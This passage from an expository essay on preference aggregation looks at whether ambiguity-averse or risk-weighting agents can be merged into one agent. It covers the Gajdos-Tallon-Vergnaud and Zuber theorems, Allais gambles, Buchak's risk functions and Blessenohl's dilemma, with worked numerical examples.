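- Smooth ambiguity preferences give each prior a probability of being the right one. The agent works out the act's expected utility under each prior, applies a concave function φ to the results, so that a shortfall counts for more than an equal gain, and averages them.

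All four rules reduce to expected utility when the probabilities are known. As Danan and colleagues point out, Harsanyi's theorem therefore still applies to lotteries, so the merged agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions. Problems arise with acts, whose outcomes depend on states with unknown probabilities.

### A lottery that both members prefer

*Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud 2007) gives an example with two agents, two states and two outcomes. One agent values outcome x at 1 and y at 0, and the other values them the opposite way, like agents 1 and 2 in our earlier examples. Both follow the maxmin rule and know nothing about the states, so each considers every probability of state s from 0 to 1.

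Suppose an act gives x in s and y in t. Both agents value it at 0, because Agent 1's worst prior makes t certain and Agent 2's makes s certain. But a merged agent with equal weights gets 0.5 in either state, so it values the act at 0.5.

We can turn this into a conflict by offering a lottery with a 40% chance of x, a 40% chance of y and a 20% chance of nothing, which both agents value at 0.

| Option | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value | Equal-weight sum in s | Equal-weight sum in t |
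|---|---|---|---|---|
| x in s, y in t | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The lottery | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both members prefer the lottery, so the Pareto principle requires the merged agent to prefer it. But the act is better in every state by the merged agent's own utility function, so statewise dominance requires it to choose the act. When the members had different probabilities, they agreed on a bet that was worse according to the sum. Here they agree to avoid an act that is better according to the sum, and their beliefs are identical, so limiting the Pareto principle to members who share their beliefs doesn't remove the conflict.

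Changing the weights doesn't help either. If agent 1 gets weight 0.7, the act is worth 0.7 to the merged agent in s and 0.3 in t. Both members prefer a lottery with a 20% chance of x and a 20% chance of y to the act, but the lottery's weighted sum is 0.2, which is less than the act is worth to the merged agent in either state.

The same lottery causes the same conflict under less extreme assumptions than complete ignorance and less extreme rules than maxmin. In the table below, p is the probability of s, and both agents have the same beliefs and degree of caution.

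| Rule | Both agents' view of the states | Agent 1's value for the act |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | p lies between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Choquet | s and t each have a capacity of 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Variational | c(p) = (p − 0.5)² | lowest value of p + (p − 0.5)², which is 0.25 at p = 0 |
| Smooth | two equally likely priors, one certain of s and one certain of t; φ is the square root | (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0)² = 0.25 |

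By symmetry, agent 2 also values the act at 0.25 under each rule. Both agents still value the lottery at 0.4 because its probabilities are known. A merged agent that follows any of the four rules values the act at 0.5, however cautious it is, because the weighted sum is the same in both states.

### Why the hedge disappears from the sum

The two maxmin agents each consider probabilities of s between 0.25 and 0.75. Under the act, agent 1 does well in s and badly in t, so its worst prior gives t a probability of 0.75, and a unit of utility in t counts three times as much for it as a unit in s. Agent 2 does badly in s, so a unit in s counts three times as much for it as a unit in t.

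Replacing the act with the lottery lowers agent 1's utility by 0.6 in s and raises it by 0.4 in t. Agent 1 weights the loss by 1/4 and the gain by 3/4, so it counts the change as an improvement of −0.15 + 0.3 = 0.15. Agent 2 loses 0.6 in t and gains 0.4 in s, and it also counts this as an improvement of 0.15. Both agents favor the change because each gains utility in its own bad state, which is the other's good state. But in each state one agent loses 0.6 and the other gains only 0.4, so their total utility falls by 0.2.

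The conflict does not depend on the symmetry of the example. If both agents' probabilities for s range from 0.6 to 0.8, agent 1 values the act at 0.6 and agent 2 values it at 0.2. Both would prefer a lottery with a 65% chance of x, a 25% chance of y and a 10% chance of an outcome worth 0 to each of them, although its equal-weight sum is 0.45 and the act's is 0.5. Such a lottery exists whenever the range is wider than a single point, because the agents' values for the act then add up to less than 1.

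Danan and colleagues call this "spurious hedging" and illustrate it by adapting their fishery example. Suppose the fishing and technology industries now share the same forecasts, which range from 2 to 4 degrees of warming. The fishing industry focuses on the worst case and supports the expensive defence. If a neighbouring country then promised to open its safe waters to the fleet after a large rise in temperature, the fishing industry would no longer need the hedge and would stop supporting the defence. Its support therefore depends on what other risks it carries, and Danan and colleagues conclude that the Pareto principle has less authority in such cases.

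Calling the agents' shared preference spurious is harder to justify here than it was for conflicting beliefs, where at least one agent had to be mistaken. The two agents in our lottery example have the same information, and each would get a known 40% chance of its favourite outcome instead of a chance that could be almost anything. A planner who cares about total welfare can reasonably object to the 20% chance that neither agent gets its favourite outcome, but agents deciding whether to merge have less reason to accept an act they both like less.

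The total can be ambiguous even when no member faces ambiguity. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, imagine a planner who can either protect two of three buildings fully against an earthquake or give each of the three a 2/3 chance of surviving. If two are fully protected, exactly one building collapses. With equal protection, every owner faces a known risk, but the distribution of the total is unknown because nobody knows how likely the buildings are to collapse together. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in this model, more equal protection always means more ambiguity about the total. An agent that adds up the expected losses is indifferent, since it expects one collapse either way. A planner who is averse to this ambiguity adds an aversion that none of the owners needs to have about their own building.

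### The theorem of Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud

The general result concerns acts with two parts, such as "f if event E happens, otherwise g". Its premises apply to the merged agent as well as to the members:

- Every agent has complete, transitive and continuous preferences.
- There is a shared set of options that no agent can use as a hedge. Mixing one of these options into two-part acts built from the set, in the same proportion, doesn't change how the agent ranks those acts. For maxmin and Choquet agents, the lotteries form such a set.
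- Every agent obeys a weak sure-thing principle. If it strictly prefers "f if E, otherwise h" to "g if E, otherwise h", it must not have the opposite strict preference when another option from the set replaces h in both acts.
- The members satisfy the diversity condition within the shared set.
- The merged agent strictly prefers one act to another whenever every member does.

The merged agent's value for a two-part act is therefore a weighted sum of the members' values for it. Two members can both have positive weight only if both are ambiguity neutral about E. So an ambiguity-averse member must have all the weight or none, even if the other members are equally averse.

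Ellsberg's choices are compatible with the weak sure-thing principle but violate Savage's stronger version, under which changing the bets' common payoff on yellow does not affect their ranking. The weak version applies only when f and g are each constant on E, whereas a bet on red pays different amounts for a red ball and a black one. Maxmin agents satisfy the weak principle because it follows from statewise dominance.

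The theorem holds however much or little the members' beliefs differ. Gajdos and colleagues therefore argue that in economic models where one "representative agent" stands for a whole population, a representative maxmin agent makes little sense, even if everyone in the population has the same set of priors.

The proof uses a measure of how much an agent minds the uncertainty about E. Take two options f and g from the shared set, and write fEg for "f if E, otherwise g". Someone who had both fEg and gEf would get f once and g once, whatever happened. An ambiguity-neutral agent's values for these two acts therefore add up to its values for f and g. For other agents there is a gap:

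V(fEg) + V(gEf) − V(f) − V(g) = k |V(f) − V(g)|.

The number k depends on the agent and the event, but not on f and g. It is negative for an ambiguity-averse agent. For a maxmin agent, it is the lowest probability of E minus the highest, so a range from 0.25 to 0.75 gives −0.5. Agent 1 values "x in s, y in t" and "y in s, x in t" at 0.25 each, which totals 0.5, while the values of x and y by themselves total 1.

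1. Mixing a two-part act with options from the shared set produces the convexity that the geometric proof of Harsanyi's theorem requires. The Pareto condition then makes V₀ a weighted sum of the members' values.
2. By the diversity condition, there are two options that only agent 1 ranks. For these, the merged agent's gap is just agent 1's gap times agent 1's weight, so the merged agent must have the same k as agent 1. The same argument applies to every member with positive weight.
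3. If two members have positive weight, we can find options f and g such that agent 1 prefers f, agent 2 prefers g and the merged agent is indifferent. With equal weights, x and y will do. The merged agent's gap is now zero, because V₀(f) = V₀(g). But its gap is also the weighted sum of the members' gaps, each of which is k times a positive number. So k must be zero.

The merged agent must be as cautious as agent 1 when only agent 1 has something at stake, and not cautious at all when the two agents' stakes offset each other.

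The theorem does not cover smooth or variational preferences. Agents with these preferences become less cautious as the stakes shrink, so mixing two acts with the same lottery can change the agents' ranking of the acts. Gajdos and colleagues give a separate counterexample for smooth preferences, in which both members give the event a probability of ½ and may have the same φ. They conjecture a more general impossibility.

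### Rows and columns

An earlier version of the paper, *On the impossibility of preference aggregation under uncertainty* (2005), traces the impossibility to a conflict between two kinds of monotonicity. The Pareto principle requires the merged agent to prefer one act to another when every member does, and dominance requires it to do so when the act's outcome is better in every event. Together, these conditions determine almost everything about the preferences of all the agents involved, though each seems harmless on its own.

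Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves this for a class of preferences that includes all four cautious rules. He requires only that every agent have complete, transitive and continuous preferences, follow expected utility for lotteries and satisfy statewise dominance. He also assumes that there are finitely many states, that every agent cares about what happens in each of them, and that the diversity condition holds. His Pareto principle applies whenever at least one member has a strict preference and none has the opposite one, even if some are indifferent. Merging is then possible only if all the members maximize subjective expected utility with the same probabilities. The merged agent must use those probabilities too, and its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

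Mongin and Pivato independently reached the same conclusion in *Ranking Multidimensional Alternatives and Uncertain Prospects*. In their 2015 abstract, they describe the result as apparently the strongest existing form of Harsanyi's theorem.

We can write an act as a table of utilities, with a row for each member and a column for each state.

| | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | b |
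| Agent 2 | c | d |

By the Pareto principle, the merged agent must welcome any change to the top row that agent 1 welcomes, whatever the bottom row contains. This makes the row separable, meaning that the merged agent can evaluate it without looking at the other cells. Statewise dominance makes the columns separable too, because the merged agent must welcome any change that improves the outcome in s, whatever happens in t. Zuber credits this observation to Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin's *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*.

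Rows and columns overlap, which brings in a theorem by the economist Terence Gorman. If two overlapping groups of cells are separable, then so are their overlap, their union and the cells that belong to just one of them. The top row and the left column overlap in a. The merged agent must therefore be able to evaluate b and c together, without regard to a and d, even though b and c belong to different members and different states. By repeating this step, we find that every group of cells is separable. Gérard Debreu had shown that a continuous ranking with this property has an additive form, in which each cell contributes its own amount to the total:

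f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₃(c) + f₄(d).

Harsanyi's theorem for lotteries already tells us how the merged agent values a column. In state s it uses w₁a + w₂c, and in state t it uses w₁b + w₂d. The additive form can agree with these weighted sums for all possible utilities only if every cell's contribution is a straight-line function. Up to a constant, the total must then be

q(w₁a + w₂c) + r(w₁b + w₂d)

for some positive numbers q and r. Now we can read off the rows. By the Pareto principle, agent 1 must rank its own prospects by qa + rb, which is expected utility with probabilities in the ratio q to r. Agent 2 must rank its prospects by qc + rd, with the same probabilities. The formula has no room for the maxmin agents in our example, whose rate of exchange between the two states jumps from 3 to ⅓ when the better state becomes the worse one.

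Zuber solves the equation that requires the merged agent to reach the same verdict whether it works along the rows or down the columns, rather than using Gorman's theorem directly. Acts whose outcomes are lotteries make this easier, because mixing lotteries fills in the intermediate utilities. Mongin and Pivato's version also covers other tables, such as baskets of goods over time, but needs more technical assumptions about which tables are possible.

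Harsanyi assumed expected utility, whereas here it is a conclusion. Gajdos and colleagues quote Blackorby and colleagues making the same point about a related theorem. Deriving expected utility strengthens the case for the merged agent to maximize it. We asked earlier why members who maximize expected utility shouldn't let a committee that doesn't do so decide for them. According to Zuber, Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2009 that if the committee satisfies statewise dominance, it must maximize expected utility too, using a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The result here is less helpful to members who don't maximize expected utility, because it shows that they can't be merged in this way but gives them no reason to think their preferences are mistaken.

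### Letting the weights vary with the state

When members maximize subjective expected utility with different probabilities, the merged agent can satisfy the Pareto principle by varying each member's weight from state to state. This does not work when members are ambiguity-averse, a case the theorem of Gajdos and colleagues already allows for.

Suppose again that agent 1's probability of s lies between 0.25 and 0.75. It prefers a 30% chance of x to getting x only in s, and also to getting x only in t. If the alternative to x is nothing, agent 2 is indifferent, so the merged agent should follow agent 1. But if the merged agent gives agent 1's utility a weight of m in s and n in t, then m and n must each be less than 0.3(m + n). Adding these conditions gives m + n < 0.6(m + n), which is impossible for positive weights. The merged agent could agree with agent 1 by being ambiguity averse itself,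 but then it would be too cautious when the members' stakes offset each other.

### Members with the same tastes

The impossibility depends on the diversity condition. If all members rank lotteries the same way and differ only in their beliefs, consistent merging is possible. Zuber reports that Hervé Crès, Itzhak Gilboa and Nicolas Vieille proved this for maxmin agents in 2011.

A simple version averages the members' values. Suppose two advisers to a firm agree on what every outcome is worth, but one puts the probability that a project succeeds between 0.2 and 0.4, and the other puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. They value a prize of 1 on success at 0.2 and 0.6, which average to 0.4. A merged maxmin agent, whose probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.6 (the averages of the advisers' bounds), also values the prize at 0.4. For a prize on failure, the advisers' values are 0.6 and 0.2, and the merged agent's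 value is again 0.4. The two methods agree for every act because the same state is always worse for both advisers, so their aversions to ambiguity never offset each other.

Zuber finds it restrictive to assume that people have exactly the same tastes. The assumption suits a panel of experts with a common goal, but it excludes people with different tastes, the case Harsanyi's theorem was about.

### Taking the lowest of the members' values

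Gajdos and colleagues also mention a merged agent that values each act at the lowest value any member gives it. This agent respects every unanimous strict preference. In our example with probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, it values the act at 0.25 and the lottery at 0.4, so it chooses the lottery, as both members would.

The theorem doesn't apply to the rule because the merged agent is no longer neutral about lotteries. As under Danan's rule of taking the lowest weighted sum, the merged agent prefers a coin flip between x and y to either outcome, which violates independence. Gajdos and colleagues say that it isn't clear which axioms the rule satisfies beyond the basic ones.

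This rule violates statewise dominance. A lottery with a 10% chance of x, a 10% chance of y and an 80% chance of nothing is worth 0.1 to both members. The merged agent therefore ranks it above x and above y, each of which is worth 0 to one of the members, but below the act that always gives one or the other. The rule's rankings also depend on the scales chosen for the members' utilities. Someone willing to give up dominance seems to have little reason to choose this rule over a weighted sum of the members' values.

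### Giving up dominance

Gajdos and colleagues prove that the weighted sum survives if the merged agent need not obey the weak sure-thing principle. Suppose the other premises hold and, for the merged agent, mixing in an option from the shared set never changes the ranking of any two acts. It then satisfies the Pareto condition if and only if

V₀(f) = λ₁V₁(f) + … + λₙVₙ(f) + μ

for all two-part acts, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Each Vᵢ is the member's own value for the act, including the effect of its caution. With equal weights, the merged agent in our example values the act at 0.25 and the lottery at 0.4. It chooses the lottery even though its own utility function puts the act ahead in both states.

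Whether this is a fault depends on what the weighted sum is for. If it measures total welfare, the merged agent gives up 0.1 of welfare in every state with no gain in return. But neither member sees the lottery as dominated. By taking the lottery instead of the act, Agent 1 would lose 0.6 in s and gain 0.4 in t, and it has reasons to want that exchange. The act is better in both states only on the merged agent's scale, and members who merged to pursue their own goals may not care about that scale. Gajdos and colleagues object that the merged agent would then fail a standard of rationality that its members meet.

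An agent that can't evaluate one state at a time may also have no stable preferences once it learns something. Suppose our merged agent has chosen the lottery and learns, before running it, that the state is s. It now values x at 0.5 and the lottery at 0.4, so it wants to switch to x. If it learned instead that the state was t, it would want to switch to y. If it is free to switch, the members end up with the act they wanted to avoid. So the merged agent must be able to commit to the lottery in advance, much as the parties in Critch and Russell's scheme must stick to their contract after the bets are settled.

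Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, conclude that we must choose whether to evaluate members first or states first. Their members maximize subjective expected utility, so only the merged agent can be averse to ambiguity. In the members-first version, the merged agent assigns each member a set of beliefs, finds that member's lowest expected utility over the set, and then combines the results with weights that favour whoever is worse off. In the states-first version, it combines the members' utilities within each state, again favouring the worse off, and then takes the lowest expected value over its own set of beliefs.

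In the members-first version, the full Pareto principle requires the merged agent to judge each member's prospects by that member's own probabilities, but it does not fix the weights. The principle is more restrictive in the states-first version, where it allows only a plain weighted sum and so rules out both caution and any special concern for the worse off.

A designer who would rather keep dominance can weaken the Pareto principle instead, for example by applying it only where each member's preference holds under all of that member's priors. The weaker principle does not apply to our act and lottery, because the act is better under some of agent 1's priors. Danan and colleagues show that this principle gives the same result as for members with Bewley preferences. It does not constrain how cautious the merged agent should be, so the designer could make that agent ambiguity neutral even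 if every member is averse to ambiguity.

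## Agents who weight risks by rank

The cautious agents of the last section all maximize expected utility when they know the probabilities. Many people depart from it even then. Maurice Allais published the classic example in 1953, using gambles like these on a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| B | $1m | $1m | $1m |
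| C | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1m | $1m |

People typically prefer B, a sure $1 million, to A, which carries a small risk of paying nothing, and they also prefer C to D. A and B pay the same on tickets 1–89, as do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. By independence, the tickets on which two gambles pay the same shouldn't affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C. No utility function for money fits the usual choices, because B has higher expected utility than A only if 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), and C has higher expected utility than D only if 0.11u($1m) is less than that sum.

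*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) mentions a reply that goes back to Howard Raiffa. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may involve regret, which would make it worse than getting nothing in gamble C. If we describe the outcomes that way, expected utility can fit the choices. Most of the work below instead treats the choices as conflicting with expected utility.

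In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva cite their own experiment, in which people who made the typical Allais choices were significantly more likely to make the typical Ellsberg choices too.

### The risk function

John Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility in 1982 to allow for such choices. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (2013) builds on it, and she argues that maximizing it can be rational. List a gamble's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting xₖ or something better. The gamble is worth

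u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, the least it can get. For each better outcome, it adds the gain in utility over the next-worst one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r is strictly convex, as with r(p) = p², each uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, and Buchak calls the agent risk-avoidant.

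Take r(p) = p² and let utility be the square root of the prize in millions, so that $5m is worth about 2.236. Gamble A is then worth

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.236 ≈ 0.980 + 0.012 = 0.992.

B is worth 1, so the agent prefers it to A. C is worth 0.10² × 2.236 ≈ 0.022 and D is worth 0.11² ≈ 0.012, so the agent also prefers C to D. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would value A at 1.11 and choose it over B.

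Diminishing marginal utility also makes people avoid gambles, but for a different reason. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient who values every year of life equally and must choose between losing 2 years for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble's expected loss is 1.8 years, so a patient who maximizes expected life-years takes it. A patient with r(p) = p² values the gamble at −18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42, and so accepts the sure loss of 2.

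Expected utility theory can also produce the cautious choice, but only with a utility function that drops by more with each further year lost. One can defend this by saying that utility just represents choices, and so combines the patient's values with their attitude to risk. That works for the two treatments but not for Allais's gambles, where no utility function for money fits the choices people commonly make.

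The risk function and the square-root utility both make the agent cautious, and the Allais choices in our calculation depend on both. If we kept r(p) = p² but set utility equal to the prize in millions, gamble A would be worth 1.02, and the agent would prefer it to B.

### Two ways to combine

Mogensen's main example has two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the risk function r(p) = p². Either each gets a welfare of 5 for certain, or a fair coin flip determines which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. The flip is worth 0 + 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, so both prefer the certain 5.

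| Option | Value to Afryea | Value to Beom-seok | Total if heads | Total if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin flip | 2.75 | 2.75 | 11 | 11 |

A merged agent can evaluate members first or states first, as in Hayashi and Lombardi's models of ambiguity. If it adds up the members' risk-weighted values, it gets 10 for the sure 5s and 5.5 for the coin flip, so it keeps the sure 5s. If it adds up welfare in each state and then applies a risk function to the totals, it gets 10 for the sure 5s and 11 for the coin flip, so it flips the coin. The choice of risk function doesn't affect the second result, because each option's total is the same however the coin lands.

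Like the maxmin agents whose probabilities ran from 0.25 to 0.75, each person gives a weight of 3/4 to the side of the coin on which they would lose, but here everyone knows the coin is fair. We could apply Harsanyi's theorem to lotteries when members were ambiguity-averse, but risk-weighting members violate independence even for lotteries, so we can no longer start from the theorem.

A merged agent that favours whoever is worse off can avoid the conflict in this case. If it regards 11 for one member and 0 for the other as no better than 2.75 each, it ranks the flip as worse whichever way the coin lands, and it agrees with both members. Buchak argues in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* for an ethics that gives extra weight to the relatively worse off.

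### Blessenohl's dilemma

The problem can't always be avoided that way. Simon Blessenohl argued in "Risk Attitudes and Social Choice" (2020) that taking other people's risk attitudes into account leads to a dilemma. As Pietro Cibinel describes it in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), we must sometimes choose either an act when everyone prefers another, or an act that is sure to turn out worse than another.

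Mogensen gives three premises for the general version. The first is the Pareto principle, applied to risk-weighted values. The second, dominance, forbids strictly preferring an act to one whose outcome is at least as good in every state. The third, anonymity, makes two outcomes equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. None of these premises requires adding up welfare, so egalitarians face the dilemma too.

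Suppose Afryea still has r(p) = p², but Beom-seok is adventurous and has r(p) = 2p − p², which gives an even chance a weight of 3/4.

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 4 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 4 |
| Second | Afryea 4, Beom-seok 10 | Afryea 4, Beom-seok 0 |

Afryea values the first act at 2.5 and the second at 4. Beom-seok values them at 4 and 7.5. Both prefer the second, but in each state the two acts differ only in who gets which welfare level, so by anonymity their outcomes are equally good. If we add 0.1 to everyone's welfare under the first act, its outcome is better in both states, but both people still prefer the second.

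The dilemma is usually posed for people with different attitudes to risk, and such cases are easy to build. But the difference isn't necessary. Mogensen adapts an example from Jacob Nebel in which Afryea and Beom-seok both have r(p) = p² and a welfare equal to the square root of their wealth in millions:

| Gamble and person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, Afryea | $1m | $5m | $0 |
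| E, Beom-seok | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| F, Afryea | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| F, Beom-seok | $0 | $5m | $0 |

F gives Afryea Allais's gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C, while E gives Afryea A and Beom-seok D. Both therefore prefer F. But on every ticket, E and F pay out the same amounts of money, though who gets which amount may differ. Adding 0.005 to everyone's welfare under E makes E better on every ticket, but both people still prefer F.

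The conflict with anonymity doesn't depend on risk weighting either, if welfare has a scale of its own. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) stresses that people can maximize expected utility and still be averse to risks in welfare. In the coin example with different attitudes, suppose Afryea maximizes the expected square root of her welfare and Beom-seok maximizes the expected square. They make the same choices as before, so the conflict arises again.

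Giving up anonymity helps when members maximize expected utility, but not when they weight risks by rank. Harsanyi's method can still merge members who maximize expected utility. The merged agent takes a weighted sum of Afryea's square roots and Beom-seok's squares, and satisfies both Pareto and dominance. It loses only anonymity, since it no longer treats equal amounts of welfare alike.

When members make Allais's choices, no formula for combining their utilities satisfies both Pareto and dominance for all tables of utilities. By the separability argument of the last section, an agent that satisfies both must add up separate contributions from each member in each state. A member's ranking of two gambles then can't depend on the amount paid on tickets where both gambles pay the same, but Allais's choices do depend on that amount. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026) trace the mathematics to a 1948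 result by Nataf in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*. They conclude that there is no "middle ground", so once we allow any interaction between the cells of such a table, we must give up separate evaluation of either the members or the states.

### What survives when the probabilities are known

Blackorby and colleagues study both requirements without assuming that anyone maximizes expected utility. When probabilities are subjective and can vary between people, they prove three impossibility results. When everyone, including the merged agent, has the same objective probabilities, they find conditions under which merging is possible. Subjective expected utility meets these conditions, as do some versions of prospect theory, of subjectively weighted utility and of anticipated utility (Quiggin's name for his theory). The merged agent then maximizes a weighted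 sum of the members' utilities or, more generally, of transformed utilities.

This is compatible with the impossibility for Allais's choices because it covers only some ways of weighting risks. An additive formula can weight each state's utility by something other than the state's probability, so two members who both weight a rare flood at twice its probability in every comparison can be merged. But the weight can't depend on whether the state is good or bad for the member. With r(p) = p², heads has a weight of 1/4 for someone who wins on heads and 3/4 for someone who loses on it, so the formula excludes that version.

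Weights that ignore rank can make an agent prefer a worse option. Suppose an agent squares the probability of each outcome separately and counts a sure 10 as one outcome with a weight of 1. It values a coin flip between 10 and 11 at 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 11 = 5.25, so it prefers the sure 10, even though the flip never gives less than 10. Li and colleagues recount that Peter Fishburn objected to separate probability weights for this reason in 1978. The original prospect theory partly used such weights, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman repaired it in 1992 by adopting Quiggin's ranks. Using ranks makes these theories sensible for one person, but it also prevents merging.

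### Overriding the members

Richard Pettigrew gives up the Pareto principle. According to Mogensen, he proposes averaging the members' risk functions, with more weight for the more risk-avoidant, and applying the resulting collective function to total welfare. One objection is that this overrides both people's preferences in the coin-flip case. Pettigrew replies that any plausible decision theory that values outcomes by their total welfare must do this, since the flip is guaranteed to produce more total welfare.

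Mogensen accepts that the flip may be the right choice but objects to the justification for it. We were supposed to consult people's risk functions out of respect for their attitudes to risk, and that respect can't justify a rule that overrides what both of them want. I think he is right, though someone could still accept Pettigrew's rule for another reason.

A planner might also deny that we owe such respect. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* points out that if you should defer to a single patient's risk attitude, it seems highly plausible that you should also follow the unanimous preference of many people. If you should instead apply the same risk-neutral attitude to everybody, some of the conflict goes away, but members who are merging to pursue their own goals have little reason to agree to that.

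Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives a strong argument for dominance. He imagines an adviser who knows which state is actual and ranks outcomes as the decision-maker does. When one act is better in every state, the decision-maker already knows what the adviser would recommend, and it would be odd to ignore that advice. But the argument assumes that the decision-maker has a ranking of outcomes worth consulting. As with the ambiguity-averse agents, members who merge by agreement may not care about the merged agent's ranking. An adviser who ranked outcomes as Afryea does would recommend the flip on heads and the sure 5 on tails, so she can't know the advice in advance.

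Li and colleagues also favour keeping dominance, because mutually exclusive events can't physically interact. Only one side of the coin will come up, so what happens on heads shouldn't affect the value of what happens on tails. This argument is too strong for anyone who wants to defend risk-weighting members. Paul Samuelson, whom they quote, thought it a good reason to accept the strong independence axiom, which would make Allais's choices a mistake.

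### Accepting a dominated choice

Someone who gives up dominance can add up the members' risk-weighted values. Mogensen thinks that the reasons for respecting risk attitudes support this method, because both people would choose the sure 5 for themselves, so the choice can be justified to each of them. He adds that a consequentialist can't accept the method, because something other than the goodness of outcomes must guide the choice.

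The method also needs a fixed membership. Someone who may never exist has no level of welfare in some states, and so arguably no risk-weighted value. One could try to repair this by taking each possible population in turn, adding up its members' risk-weighted values on the assumption that it exists, and then applying the risk function to these sums. Mogensen credits Tim L. Williamson with a counterexample, which has three equally likely states:

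| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | never exists, or 1 |

If Csaba doesn't exist in state 3, each state has a different population, with sums of 4, 10 and 10. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 ≈ 6.67. If Csaba exists there with a welfare of 1, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so we must first work out each member's value across those two states. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1, worth 0.25. These values sum to 5.25, so the gamble is worth only 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 ≈ 4.56. Giving Csaba a life worth living makes the gamble worse because grouping states together changes a risk-weighted value, but not an expected utility. A fixed group of agents deciding whether to merge doesn't face this problem.

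Cibinel wants to keep both Pareto and dominance, and questions whether welfare alone determines how good an outcome is. He compares a sure welfare level of 5 for each of two people with a fair gamble between (10, 0) and (0, 10). If both people are averse to risk, Pareto favours the sure outcome. Since the two unequal outcomes are equally good, (5, 5) must then be better than either. If both people love risk, it must be worse. The welfare levels are the same in both cases, so the value of an outcome must depend on something besides welfare, such as people's attitudes to risk.

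He restricts the Pareto principle to people who are rational and share all their evidence with the planner, which makes it hard to blame the members. But he proves that every theory of this kind is flawed, because it either fails to respect the value of welfare in at least one important sense or gives some people's welfare priority over others' in riskless choices because of their attitudes to risk.

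Letting attitudes affect the value of outcomes isn't enough for Nebel's case, because Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitudes under E and F. The outcomes would also have to include the risks that people ran before reaching them. This applies Raiffa's point about regret to a group. But dominance then rules out much less, because the same levels of welfare count as a different outcome when they are reached through a different gamble.

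### From dominance to an expected sum

We can also ask what dominance implies without assuming that the merged agent maximizes expected utility. We have seen that Fleurbaey's answer is a weighted sum if the members maximize expected utility. His *Assessing risky social situations* contains the first half of a short derivation. For each outcome, there is a level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. By dominance, we can replace the outcome in each state with one where everyone has that level. Everyone then faces the same gamble, and if the merged agent follows their unanimous preference in this special case, it must rank gambles by the expected value of the equal level.

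The other half follows from the full Pareto principle. Each member is indifferent between a coin flip over two outcomes and an outcome that gives every member the average of their utilities from the two outcomes. The merged agent must be indifferent too, so the equal level for the average outcome is the average of the two equal levels. A continuous function has this property everywhere only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

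Members who weight risks by rank can follow the first half. If they all have the risk function r, the merged agent applies r to the equal levels. If their attitudes differ, the merged agent can use Pettigrew's averaged function instead. The risk-weighted formula is linear in r, so if every member prefers one shared gamble to another, an agent with any average of their risk functions does too. Evaluating states first therefore respects unanimity whenever all members fare alike in every state. The conflict comes from gambles that help one member in states where they hurt another.

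Deciding how cautious a group should be is hard even when its members maximize expected utility. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, assumes the Pareto principle and requires the group to become more risk-averse when its members do. Together, these conditions imply that as long as the members' rankings of sure outcomes stay the same, the group must always have the same member's attitude to risk.

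Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, do not assume that the members or the merged agent maximize expected utility. They weaken the Pareto principle so that it applies only where attitudes to risk can't matter. One prospect stochastically dominates another for a member if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding any given level of welfare, and a higher chance for some level. If one prospect dominates another for some members and gives the rest the same chances, the merged agent must prefer it. If every member has the same chances under both, the merged agent must be indifferent.

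Their theorem has finitely many equally likely states and at least three members. The merged agent satisfies statewise dominance, can rank all sure outcomes and does so continuously. There is also a compensation axiom, by which any outcome is exactly as good as one where a single chosen member has some level of welfare and everyone else has 0. It follows that the merged agent ranks prospects by the expected value of

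φ₁(w₁) + … + φₙ(wₙ),

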